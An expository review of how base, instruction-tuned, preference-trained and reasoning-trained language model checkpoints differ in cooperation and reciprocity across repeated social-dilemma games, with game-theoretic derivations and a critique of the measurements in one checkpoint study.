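# How training stages change reciprocity in language models: base, instruction-tuned, preference-trained and reasoning-trained models in repeated games

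## Training stages, repeated games and how reciprocity is measured

Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Economists and biologists study it in repeated games, where the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can see each other's past moves. Researchers now test large language models, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, with the same games. A prompt describes the payoffs and past rounds, the model chooses a move, and the experimenter adds the result to the prompt for the next round.

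A language model goes through several kinds of training before release, and any of them might change how it treats a partner. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games and attributed the large differences in how much they cooperated to the training that developers apply after a model has learned to predict text. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, concluded that models with extra training in reasoning pursue short-term gain, which destabilizes long-term cooperation. Both claims need careful testing, because a model can cooperate constantly while ignoring its partner, and whether a calculating player should defect depends on the game.

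### What each stage optimises

In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through billions or trillions of examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). At every position in a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model will continue any document but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. When the document is a record of a game, the model's "move" is a prediction of how such a record continues, so any reciprocity it shows comes from the pretraining text.

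The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), produces an instruction-tuned model. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes each example as a pair (x, y), where x is a prompt and y is an ideal response written by a human. The computation is nearly the same as in pretraining, since the model still predicts tokens, but the text now consists of examples of how an assistant should reply.

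Preference training drops imitation. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, a separate reward model learns to turn such verdicts into a score, and reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its responses score higher. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A cheaper method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on the preferred and rejected responses directly and skips the explicit reward model. Developers want this stage because politeness, tone or harmlessness rarely come down to one correct answer that a model could copy. (There is a formula for how the scores reweight the probabilities that the model had before.)

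Reasoning training is reinforcement learning too, with a different judge. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the common objective, which in simplified notation is

J(θ) = E[r(o)],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, o for an output that it writes in reply to a prompt, r(o) for the reward on that output, and E for the average over prompts and outputs. Under RLHF, r is the learned reward model. In reasoning training, r is a rule that compares the output with a reference answer, or runs the code and checks whether it works. The model usually writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and the reward depends on whether the answer is right.

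These standard training objectives do not involve a partner or score a model for returning a favour or punishing a cheat, so any change in reciprocity from one stage to the next is a by-product. Example responses may show considerateness, raters may like generous answers, and practice on mathematics may strengthen a tendency to compute the best reply. These explanations are guesses until somebody compares the stages.

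The order of stages also varies. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes a typical sequence of three stages, ending with either preference optimisation or reinforcement learning on a domain such as mathematics. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, developers who want reasoning or agent skills often skip preference tuning altogether. Other developers use all of these kinds of training. NVIDIA did so for Nemotron-Cascade-8B, one of the models that Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) study in *COOPSHIFT*, and published its checkpoints (versions saved after each stage). The model first went through SFT on dialogue, reasoning and code, then RLHF, then a stage that rewarded following explicit constraints on the response. Next came mathematics with a reward for correct answers, programming with a reward for passing tests, and finally software repair with a reward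 for resembling a reference patch. Only published checkpoints like these let outsiders compare stages within one lineage, meaning the checkpoints descended from a single base model. Finished models from different companies may differ at every stage.

Papers use the names of training stages inconsistently. Liu and colleagues label one checkpoint from after SFT in each of seven lineages "Aligned", but four of these came from DPO, two from RLHF and one, a model built for mathematics, from GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses "aligned" for the post-trained model in each of 120 pairs. Jung and colleagues call Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "instruction-tuned" but attribute such models' good behaviour to RLHF. Results stay comparable if "instruction-tuned" means a model that has had SFT and nothing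 later, "preference-trained" means one that has had RLHF, DPO or a similar method, and "post-trained" means any model past the base stage.

### Two games and their temptation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Jung and colleagues use, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) states the general conditions in terms of four payoffs: T for the temptation to defect, R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection and S for the sucker's payoff. A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S, and 2R > T + S so that two players cannot do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

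The public goods game extends the conflict to a group. Each player has one unit and either keeps it or puts it into a pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and shares it equally among all the players, including those who contributed nothing. Liu and colleagues give an example with three players and a multiplier of 1.8, so each player receives 0.6 for each unit that anyone contributes.

| Own move | Neither other contributes | One other contributes | Both others contribute |
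|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Keep | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Keeping the unit earns a player 0.4 more in every column, because a player who contributes gives up 1 and gets 0.6 back. But the other two players also gain 0.6 each, so every contribution makes the group 0.8 richer. Each player earns 1.8 if all three contribute and 1.0 if all three keep their units.

### Why a calculating player may cooperate

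In a single round, given the payoffs in the table, a player who cares only about their own points does best by defecting. Repeating the game changes the calculation, because a player who defects in one round may lose the others' cooperation in later rounds.

The simplest threat is grim trigger: contribute until somebody defects, then never contribute again. To see when the threat is strong enough, suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ, and that all three players follow grim trigger. (The same comparison turns up far from the laboratory; *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) applies it to rivals who can manipulate a search engine's rankings.) A player who goes on contributing expects 1.8 now, 1.8 again with probability δ, and so on, which sums to 1.8 / (1 − δ). A player who keeps the unit gets 2.2 once and then 1.0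 in every later round, for a total of 2.2 + 1.0 × δ / (1 − δ). Multiply both totals by (1 − δ), and contributing is at least as good when

1.8 ≥ 2.2 (1 − δ) + 1.0 δ,

or

δ ≥ (2.2 − 1.8) / (2.2 − 1.0) = 1/3.

So against grim trigger, defecting earns less than cooperating if the chance of another round is above one in three. For the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same formula, (T − R) / (T − P), gives a threshold of one half.

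Experiments with language models often use continuation probabilities far above such thresholds. Liu and colleagues told their models there was a 99% chance of another round. At that probability, the contributor in the worked example expects 180 points and the defector 101.2. The study used eight versions of the public goods game. The version least favourable to cooperation, with three players and a return of only 0.4 to each player per unit contributed, has a threshold of 75%. Skill at calculation alone does not explain why a model defects in such a game.

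Meeting the threshold means that self-interested players can sustain cooperation, not that they will cooperate. If everyone else always keeps their unit, a player's best reply is to do the same, so universal defection is also stable. For cooperation to last, players must also expect the others to carry out the threat to punish defection. If reasoning training only made a model better at calculating, the model would have a reason to defect in a one-round game but no such clear reason in an open-ended one.

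### A known last round

The argument fails if the players know when the game will end. In a game with ten announced rounds, a self-interested player defects in round ten because there are no later rounds to influence. Everyone can foresee this, and nothing they do in round nine will change it, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same reasoning, known as backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

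In human experiments, as Affonso summarises them, cooperation declines towards the end of the game but usually holds at 10 to 20% in the final round. The language models he tested in games announced as ten rounds long were more extreme. Gemini 3 Pro began at 86.9% cooperation, stayed above 54% through round nine and fell to zero in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. This may reflect a commitment to cooperation for its own sake, or, as Affonso concedes, the model may simply not apply backward induction here. He ran only one trial per combination of game and opponent for these frontier models, so the percentages are rough.

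When players know which round is the last, self-interest can also look like a grudge. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, a model now several generations old, play ten rounds against a partner who defected once at the start and cooperated ever after. GPT-4 never cooperated again. As the researchers point out, a player maximising its points would also defect in a finite game against someone who always cooperates. But when they told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it went back to cooperating in round three. Under backward induction, defection is the best choice whether or not partners make mistakes, so maximising points does not by itself explain GPT-4's behaviour.

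Some designs vary how the game ends. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) has "Dice" sessions, in which models are told the probability that the game continues after each round, and "Finite" sessions, in which the prompt gives a fixed number of rounds. A fixed ending matters to the player only if it is announced. Liu and colleagues stopped every game after 200 rounds but never told the models, so the models had no known last round from which to begin backward induction.

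### From cooperation rates to conditional probabilities

Researchers usually summarize a game by the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which the player cooperated. This rate is easy to compute and affects how much the players earn, but it combines several behaviors that training could change separately.

The opening move comes before any history, so it shows how a player treats a stranger. After that, a player that remembers only the previous round can face four situations: both players cooperated (CC), it cooperated and its partner defected (CD), it defected and its partner cooperated (DC), or both defected (DD). *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) describes such a player completely by its probability of cooperating in the first round and its probabilities of cooperating after each situation, p(CC), p(CD), p(DC) and p(DD).

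Retaliation is defection in answer to a partner's defection. A player who always retaliates after being exploited has p(CD) = 0. Researchers use "forgiveness" for two things. Affonso uses it for the probability of cooperating straight after the partner has defected, which is one minus the probability of retaliating. In ordinary speech it more often means resuming cooperation with a partner who has done the same. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, never forgives in Affonso's sense, and neither does grim trigger. But tit-for-tat resumes cooperation right after the partner does, while grim trigger never resumes it. This difference shows in p(DC), the probability of cooperating when one's own last move was a defection and the partner's was not, which is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for grim trigger.

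The reciprocity gap is the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated, minus the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. It measures responsiveness as a single number, which is 1 for a player who always copies the partner's last move, 0 for one who ignores the partner, and −1 for one who always does the opposite. In a public goods game with several partners, the matching comparison is between rounds after everyone else contributed and rounds after nobody else did. Affonso reports both probabilities for his models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection, a gap of 0.88. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, with rates of 2.1% and 1.0% and a gap of about 0.01. Llama 3.3 70B has a slightly negative gap, with rates of 14.3% and 22.2%.

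In theory, the reciprocity gap also determines whether a selfish partner gains by defecting. Glynatsi and colleagues use a simple prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the partner a benefit b. Suppose a player always cooperates after cooperation, and cooperates with probability q after defection. A partner who always defects earns b × q a round on average, while one who always cooperates earns b − c. Always defecting therefore earns more only if q is greater than 1 − c/b, or equivalently, if the reciprocity gap (1 − q) is smaller than c/b. If the benefit is three times the cost, the player can leave two in three defections unpunished without giving a selfish partner a reason to defect.

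Their result also holds for longer memories. A player who counts the partner's defections over the last n rounds must lower its cooperation by at least c/(nb) for each one, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit. If the benefit is three times the cost, this minimum is about 33 percentage points with a memory of one round and less than one percentage point with a memory of forty. The total reduction depends on the share of remembered rounds in which the partner defected, so this theory gives no reason why a player who sees a longer record should cooperate less.

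### Why the cooperation rate misleads

Jung and colleagues designed their tests around the problem that very different strategies can earn identical scores. The problem is clearest in self-play, where every player is a copy of the same checkpoint. The table gives the cooperation rate for two copies of each player, first without errors and then over the long run when 1% of moves are the opposite of what the player's rule prescribes.

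| Player | Self-play rate, no errors | Self-play rate, 1% errors | Reciprocity gap of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 100% | 99% | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 50% | 1 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always defects | 0% | 1% | 0 |

When a perfect reciprocator plays a copy of itself without errors, it looks the same as a player that always cooperates, even when exploited. If the copies sometimes make errors, their moves look like coin flips, because one accidental defection sets off a string of retaliation. Language models do make such errors. Experimenters usually sample their answers with some randomness, so a model that cooperates 99 times in 100 will eventually defect.

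The rate is not even a property of one player. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) it comes out of a calculation that needs both players' conditional probabilities. When the two are copies who look only at each other's last move, the calculation is short. Let them cooperate with probability p after cooperation and q after defection. In the long run the rate s must reproduce itself, s = s × p + (1 − s) × q, and therefore

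s = q / (1 − (p − q)),

where p − q is the reciprocity gap. The closer the gap is to 1, the more a small change in either probability matters. Copies with p = 98% and q = 2% cooperate half the time. Raise q to 10% and the rate climbs to 83%; leave q alone and lower p to 90%, and it drops to 17%. A training stage that nudged one habit by eight points could thus produce a huge swing in self-play, which a reader might take for a change of character.

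Measuring the gap from the same self-play games raises two problems. First, the games may contain no defections. Two tit-for-tat players who make no errors always cooperate, so their games contain no data on how either would respond to a defection. Glynatsi and colleagues note that any two strategies that are never the first to defect will cooperate throughout, however differently they would respond to a defection. Second, a gap can appear without reciprocity. Suppose a player always repeats its own previous move, and both copies open with cooperation in some games and with defection in others. Across the pooled games, this player cooperates after every cooperative move by its partner and defects after every defection, so its gap is 1, the maximum, even though it ignores its partner's moves.

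Jung and colleagues' "conditional cooperation drop", p(CC) − p(CD), is a partial remedy. It compares only rounds in which the player had just cooperated, and it is correctly zero for the stubborn player. But calculating it requires rounds in which the player cooperated and the partner did not, and two copies of one model may produce few of them. Experimenters can supply those rounds by scripting the partner, or by writing the history and asking several checkpoints for the next move.

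## Checkpoints of one model playing copies of themselves

Self-play shows how copies of a model behave as a group, but it cannot isolate how the model reacts to its partner. Liu and colleagues used it to compare three checkpoints from each of seven openly released lineages: the base model, the same model after SFT, and a later checkpoint labeled "Aligned". On average, the post-trained models cooperated less than their base models in long games, and their cooperation fell more when the prompt showed more past rounds. But the lineages differ so much that few resemble the average, and some of the base models may hardly have been playing the games.

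### Seven games and 84 payoff settings

The lineages are OLMo 3, SmolLM2, InternLM2, DeepSeekMath, Zephyr (which starts from the base model Mistral-7B), Tülu 3 (from Llama 3.1) and Nemotron-Cascade (from Qwen3). All the models have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, which is small next to commercial models. Liu and colleagues tried to pair each SFT checkpoint with its actual parent. For InternLM2, they rejected one base release because it had extra pretraining that the parent lacked. The match is looser for SmolLM2, because its SFT release is listed as having a parent with an 8k context (the length of text a model can take in), while the study used the final published base model.

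Five of the games give every player the same two options and the same payoffs. One is the public goods game. The others are:

- the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma for three, in which each player can pay c points to give b points to each of the others;
- the common-pool game, in which three players extract a little or a lot from a shared resource, and each unit earns less the more they extract in total;
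- the volunteer's dilemma, in which all three players receive a benefit if anybody volunteers, but every volunteer pays a cost;
- the assurance game, in which joining a project pays more than a safe 3 points if enough others join, and nothing if they do not.

In the trust game, an investor decides whether to invest, and two trustees state whether they would return part of the proceeds. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a claim. If the claims match, both players receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower claim, plus a bonus for the lower claimant and minus an equal penalty for the higher one. A player therefore gains by undercutting the other by one step, although the two earn most together when both claim the maximum. Liu and colleagues put claims on a scale from 0 (the lowest allowed) to 100 (the highest) and exclude them from their cooperation averages.

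Payoffs varied within each game, which gave 84 settings. Every checkpoint played ten 200-round games in each setting, five with the last two rounds visible and five with the last 40, for a total of 17,640 games across all checkpoints. The prompt stated the 99% chance of another round and set long-run points as the goal. In each round the model wrote a rationale and then chose an action label. Each checkpoint also made 20 one-shot decisions per setting, from a prompt with no past rounds and no mention of future ones.

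The researchers averaged results within each lineage, then gave the seven lineages equal weight. This is sensible because thousands of rounds from one model are still evidence about only that model. Each overall mean is therefore based on seven observations.

### Less cooperation, more response to payoffs

The table gives cooperation rates with 40 rounds visible, averaged over each game's payoff settings, except for the Traveler's Dilemma, where it gives the average claim. The last three columns show how many points the rate falls from the payoffs most favourable to cooperation to the least favourable, based on a straight line fitted across the four payoff values in each game.

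| Game | Base | SFT | Aligned | Fall, base | Fall, SFT | Fall, Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58.2 | 37.7 | 37.0 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| Common pool | 64.9 | 30.6 | 23.5 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Donation | 53.8 | 13.9 | 9.7 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 75.6 | 46.9 | 39.7 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 12.8 |
| Assurance | 86.8 | 76.4 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.0 |
| Traveler's Dilemma (claim) | 39.5 | 67.1 | 61.6 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 2.2 |

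The gap is widest in the donation game, where the rate drops from 54% to 14% after SFT and to about 10% at the Aligned checkpoint. In Trust, the rate is also higher for base models than for post-trained models. The average across the seven lineages is lower after SFT than before it in 66 of the 68 settings with two options per player, and lower at the Aligned checkpoint than at base in 64.

Less giving makes a group poorer in the donation game. Players start each round with 2 points, and when b and c are both 0.6, a donation costs the giver 0.6 and hands out 1.2. Each player would end a round with about 2.32 points at the base models' average donation rate for that benefit-to-cost ratio (53%), and about 2.05 at the Aligned rate (9%).

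In the volunteer's dilemma, a lower volunteering rate can be an improvement, because one volunteer is enough and any others incur the cost without adding any benefit. In the harshest setting, volunteering costs seven-eighths of the benefit. The estimates here assume that the three players decide independently, which is a simplification, since copies that read the same history will tend to agree. At the base rate of 70%, the group nearly always has a volunteer but usually has two or three, and each player keeps an average of about 36% of the benefit after costs. At the Aligned rate of 34%, more than a quarter of rounds have no volunteer, yet each player keeps about 41%.

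The post-trained models also responded more to payoffs. In the public goods game, as the private cost of contributing a unit rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the fitted cooperation rate fell by 2.9 points for base models and by about 10 for post-trained models. In the assurance game, the base models' average rate did not change as the extra reward for a successful project shrank from 40% to 5% of the safe payoff. A self-interested player need not contribute less to the public good as the cost rises, because another round is so likely. Still, a player that cooperates at the same rate whatever the cost is probably not weighing it, so part of what SFT changed may be whether the model considers payoffs at all.

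The common-pool figures look less reliable. As the private gain from heavy extraction rose over its four values, DeepSeekMath's base model held back 97.8%, 83.4%, 83.7% and 97.8% of the time, and its Aligned checkpoint held back 8.8%, 36.5%, 34.4% and 8.9% of the time. A steadily rising temptation should not produce a dip or a hump in the middle. Liu and colleagues call this four-value grid "amended", and an earlier grid had the same end values with a single midpoint. The two middle values may come from a later batch of runs under slightly different conditions, though they do not say so. A straight line fitted to either pattern is nearly flat, so the fitted declines in restraint for this game mean little.

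### What changes when more of the past is visible

The study's central result concerns the memory curse, a fall in cooperation when models can see more past rounds. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had reported this effect in finished models. To measure it at each training stage, Liu and colleagues subtracted the cooperation rate with two visible rounds from the rate with 40. The table gives this change in percentage points, averaged over the six games with two options per player.

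| Lineage | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu 3 | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Zephyr | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Mean | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |

Every post-trained checkpoint cooperated less when given the longer record. Among the base models, only InternLM2 and Qwen3, the parent of Nemotron-Cascade, showed a clear decline. This decline, the memory curse, can therefore exist before post-training, and the claim is that post-training amplifies it.

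About 70% of the amplification had appeared after SFT, before any preference training or reinforcement learning. Compared with their base models, the SFT checkpoints lost 6.9 points more and the Aligned checkpoints lost 9.8 points more. One possible reason is that SFT teaches a model to treat its prompt as information to act on, so the record in the prompt can influence it. The study does not test this explanation. The figures also do not show that preference training alone would have little effect, because every Aligned checkpoint had already gone through SFT.

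From SFT to Aligned, the average fell a further 2.8 points. Most of this came from Nemotron-Cascade, which fell 8.8 points, and Tülu 3, which fell 6.9, while OLMo 3 rose 4.6. Because there are only seven lineages and their results vary so much, the 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from a loss of 6.9 points to a gain of 1.2. The later training may well have made the decline worse, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

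The SFT result is less certain than an average over seven lineages might suggest. The interval for the extra loss runs from 0.2 to 13.7 points, so it only just excludes zero. Six of the seven lineages changed in the predicted direction, but if either direction were equally likely, at least six would do so one time in sixteen.

Three of the base models were also close to the ceiling for cooperation. SmolLM2's base model cooperated in about 99% of rounds or more in every symmetric two-option game, regardless of the length of the record, and those of DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3 were nearly as uniform. When a group almost never defects, its record is almost all cooperation, so showing 40 rounds adds little to showing two. Without these three lineages, the extra loss after SFT shrinks from 6.9 to 4.6 points, and the four remaining values range from a loss of 15.2 (OLMo 3) to a gain of 5.3 (InternLM2).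 Some amplification remains, but four lineages with such different results are not enough to establish it.

The effect also depends on the game. In the public goods, common-pool and donation games and the volunteer's dilemma, the average decline was steeper after SFT than at base. In the assurance game, it was steeper at base. That game is unusual because joining is the best reply when the others join, so a player has no selfish reason to leave a successful group.

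### One decision compared with 200 rounds

In the one-shot public goods game, the Aligned checkpoints contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the SFT checkpoints, and the interval for that difference excludes zero. Over 200 rounds with 40 rounds visible, the advantage disappeared (−0.8 points). In two other games it reversed between one-shot and repeated play, from +3.5 to −7.1 points in the common-pool game and from +2.7 to −7.3 in the volunteer's dilemma. Many evaluations of language models ask for a single decision, so they cannot detect these changes.

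Not all of the remaining games show this pattern. The Aligned checkpoints donated less than the SFT checkpoints in both formats, and the two barely differed in the assurance game. In the trust game, the change was in the opposite direction, from a deficit of 3.9 points to rough equality. Claims in the Traveler's Dilemma were 2.5 points higher at the Aligned checkpoint in one-shot play and 5.5 points lower in repeated play.

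The result is firm only for the volunteer's dilemma, where the difference between the checkpoints shifted by an average of 9.9 points. In all seven lineages, the shift was towards less volunteering at the Aligned checkpoint. The average shift in the public goods game was similar, at 9.4 points, but the lineages varied so much that the interval runs from 28 points in one direction to 9 in the other.

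So an evaluator who asked for one public goods decision would conclude that the later training made models more generous, while one who let the models play would find no such gain on average. The reason is less clear, because the two prompts differ in several ways. The repeated game supplies a history, but its prompt also announces a probable future and sets a long-run goal. Any of these could move the two checkpoints differently. (To deal with part of this problem, Liu and colleagues also showed different checkpoints identical past records.)

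One-shot generosity may also be limited to small or older models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in one-shot versions of four social dilemmas, and all of them always defected, whether or not they were reasoning models. If a model already never cooperates in one-shot games, a later training stage cannot reduce its cooperation in them.

### Seven base models behind one average

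Base models cooperated 54% of the time on average in the donation game, though no individual model had that rate. The table lists the lineages in order of their base models' cooperation rates and includes average claims in the Traveler's Dilemma.

| Lineage | Donation, base | Donation, SFT | Donation, Aligned | Claim, base | Claim, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 99.7 | 10.3 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 62.0 |
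| DeepSeekMath | 96.0 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 32.0 | 68.8 |
| Tülu 3 | 88.9 | 14.3 | 5.9 | 27.5 | 82.7 |
| Zephyr | 47.8 | 27.4 | 15.0 | 31.8 | 70.6 |
| InternLM2 | 42.1 | 30.9 | 34.6 | 36.5 | 63.2 |
| OLMo 3 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 86.5 | 98.0 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 0.7 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 58.2 | 24.7 |

The average works out as

(99.7 + 96.0 + 88.9 + 47.8 + 42.1 + 1.7 + 0.7) / 7 = 53.8.

Of the seven base models, three donated nearly always, two about half the time, and two almost never. The average donation rate fell 40 points after SFT, and the three lineages that started near the top (SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3) account for nine-tenths of that drop. The average for the other four fell from 23% to 16%.

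For most of these models, a high cooperation rate in the base version apparently did not reflect a judgement about the game. In the public goods game, the fitted contribution rates of the SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath, Tülu 3, Zephyr and InternLM2 base models each changed by 0.3 points or less across the whole range of payoffs. Zephyr's base model contributed 47.9%, 47.9%, 48.8% and 47.9% of the time as the return on a contribution halved. A higher rate in such a model is therefore weak evidence that it is more cooperative than its post-trained successor.

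By contrast, the base models of OLMo 3 and Nemotron-Cascade almost never donated, and donating always loses a player points in the current round. Both nearly always joined the assurance project, where joining gains points as long as the others join too. OLMo's base model volunteered 83% of the time when volunteering meant giving up one-eighth of the benefit and 30% when it meant giving up seven-eighths. Pretraining alone can therefore produce play that responds to the current round's payoffs.

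In the volunteer's dilemma, SFT weakened OLMo's response to payoffs, from a fitted fall of 49 points to one of 15. The other six lineages became more sensitive to payoffs after SFT, by between 2 and 10 points. The averages for base and SFT in that game are nearly equal (9.8 and 10.2 points) because OLMo's large decrease offsets most of the six smaller increases.

### A possible preference for the first option

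SmolLM2's base model has the strangest record. It donated, contributed, volunteered, joined and held back in about 99% of rounds or more, but its average claim in the Traveler's Dilemma was 4 out of 100. A cooperative player should make high claims in that game, because two players earn the most combined when both name the maximum. A selfish player might claim that little, but would be unlikely to donate 99.7% of the time.

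Always choosing the first option listed would explain both results if the prompts put the cooperative action first in the two-option games and listed claims from lowest to highest. A model that did this would appear extremely cooperative in every game except the Traveler's Dilemma. The other lineages loosely fit this explanation. Across the seven base models, those that donated more tended to claim less (rank correlation −0.86), whereas a general tendency to cooperate would produce the opposite pattern. SFT lowered donations and raised claims in six lineages, but raised donations and lowered claims in Nemotron-Cascade.

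This is an inference that the prompts could disprove, but Liu and colleagues do not print them. They also do not mention counterbalancing, which would mean listing cooperation first in half the games and last in the other half. Two related papers give hints but do not show what order the checkpoints saw. *The Memory Curse*, which supplied part of the later study's framework, labels contributing to the pool A0 and the highest claim A3. Tewolde and colleagues, whose approach to uncertain endings the later study follows, list cooperation first and the lowest claim first in their payoff tables.

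*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) distinguishes two biases in how models answer multiple-choice questions. A model may favour a label, giving the token "A" extra probability whatever it stands for, or it may favour a position in the list. Label bias was stronger and more regular. If contributing always has the same label and position in a game, either bias would have the same effect on the cooperation rate.

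Post-training can reverse a model's preference for an answer position. *JBBQ* (2024), a Japanese benchmark for social bias, distributes correct answers evenly over three positions. The base model LLMJP picked the first answer 73.4% of the time, while its instruction-tuned version picked the first 0.3% of the time and the third 78.8%. Other models changed much less. SWL2-70B, for example, picked the first answer 41.1% of the time before instruction tuning and 36.7% after it. This is especially a problem when comparing checkpoints, because a shift in the favourite option would change the measured cooperation rate even if the model treated its partners exactly as before.

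Having each model write a rationale before choosing does not rule out option bias. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, this bias differs between models and persists when they are prompted to reason step by step or told that the options are in random order. The practical remedy is to permute the options and average the results. A model that always takes the first of two options would then score 50% instead of 100%. If the three most cooperative base models always take the first option, the base average in the donation game would drop from 54% to about 35%. That would still exceed the SFT average of 14%, but it is unknown how permutation would change the SFT figure.

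Option order cannot explain all of these results. DeepSeekMath's and Tülu's base models made low claims, but these were well above the minimum, so the models were not taking the first option each time. After SFT, SmolLM2 joined the assurance project 95% of the time but donated only 10% of the time. Unless the order of options changed between those games, the model was responding to their content. Option bias is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the high starting points than the low rates after post-training.

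### Lineages that became more cooperative

InternLM2's results contradict the main finding about history. Its base model lost 7.6 points when the visible record grew from two rounds to 40, while its post-trained checkpoints lost less than 3. Post-training also raised its cooperation in several games. From base to SFT to Aligned, its rate of contributing to the public good rose from 37% to 39% to 46%, and its rate of joining the assurance project rose from 41% to 67% to 80%.

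Zephyr is a more puzzling exception, because preference training raised its public goods contributions from 54% to 89% but cut its donations from 27% to 15%. In both games, a player gives something up so that the others gain more in total, but the games differ in their payoffs and in whether they present the choice as a shared pool or as gifts to the other players. Preference training therefore did not teach Zephyr a general willingness to give something up for other players' benefit.

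Four of the seven Aligned checkpoints contributed more to the public good than their own base models: Zephyr by 41 points, Nemotron-Cascade by 26, InternLM2 by 9 and OLMo 3 by 3. The average across the seven lineages still fell by 21 points, because SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3 fell by between 64 and 95. DeepSeekMath's fall was so large partly because its last training stage rewarded correct mathematics rather than preferred responses.

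Liu and colleagues measure this disagreement in two games. They compute the difference between the SFT and base checkpoints for every lineage and payoff setting, then split the variance of these differences into a part between lineages and a part between payoff settings within a lineage. Lineages account for 90.8% of the variance in the public goods game and 89.8% in the common-pool game, so the measured effect of SFT depends far more on the choice of model than on the payoffs.

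This makes the average effect uncertain. In the public goods game, the differences across the seven lineages have a mean of −20 points and a standard deviation of about 40, and the 95% interval for the mean runs from −58 to +18. Another sample of seven lineages could easily show no fall at all. The common-pool game gives a clearer result, with an interval from −62 to −7, though the odd pattern across its payoffs qualifies it. Adding lineages would narrow these intervals, while adding rounds would do little.

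The study also cannot show what makes the lineages differ. They have different base models, example responses and later objectives, and any two lineages differ in more than one of these. A developer could learn more about the cause by training one base model on two sets of example responses and comparing just that pair.

### A new checkpoint is also a new partner

Even within one lineage, self-play mixes two possible causes of a change in cooperation. Replacing a base model with its SFT version changes every player at once. The SFT model may cooperate less because it responds differently to the same treatment, or because its partners, which are copies of it, treat it worse.

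Extending the earlier formula for two copies to two different players shows how much the partner can matter. Player A cooperates 98% of the time after cooperation and 10% after defection. Player B is slightly stricter, at 90% and 2%. The long-run cooperation rate of each is

s₁ = (q₁ + g₁q₂) / (1 − g₁g₂),

where q is again the probability of cooperating after a defection, g is the reciprocity gap (0.88 for both A and B), and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the player and its partner. The second column gives the rate of the player named first.

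| Pairing | Cooperation rate of the player named first |
|---|---|
| A with a copy of A | 83% |
| B with A | 48% |
| A with B | 52% |
| B with a copy of B | 17% |

Replacing A with B in self-play lowers the rate by 67 points. Replacing only the player lowers it by 35 points, and replacing the partner too lowers it by the remaining 31. A's own rate drops from 83% to 52% when it plays B instead of a copy of itself, even though its rule hasn't changed.

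The same feedback makes the memory result harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that withdraws cooperation changes what its partner sees next, so mutual withdrawal can reinforce itself if neither readily resumes cooperating. A longer visible record could strengthen this loop, since each defection stays visible for 40 rounds instead of two. A post-trained model that accidentally defects slightly more often than its base model would build up a record with more defections. It could then lose more cooperation at 40 visible rounds even if both models reacted to any given record the same way.

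Some games seem to have locked into one outcome or another. At the smallest reward in the assurance game, Nemotron-Cascade's SFT checkpoint joined the project 59% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across five runs. Random variation in individual choices would largely cancel out over 200 rounds, so a spread that wide suggests that some groups settled into joining while others mostly stayed out. In such a game, the average depends heavily on the first few rounds.

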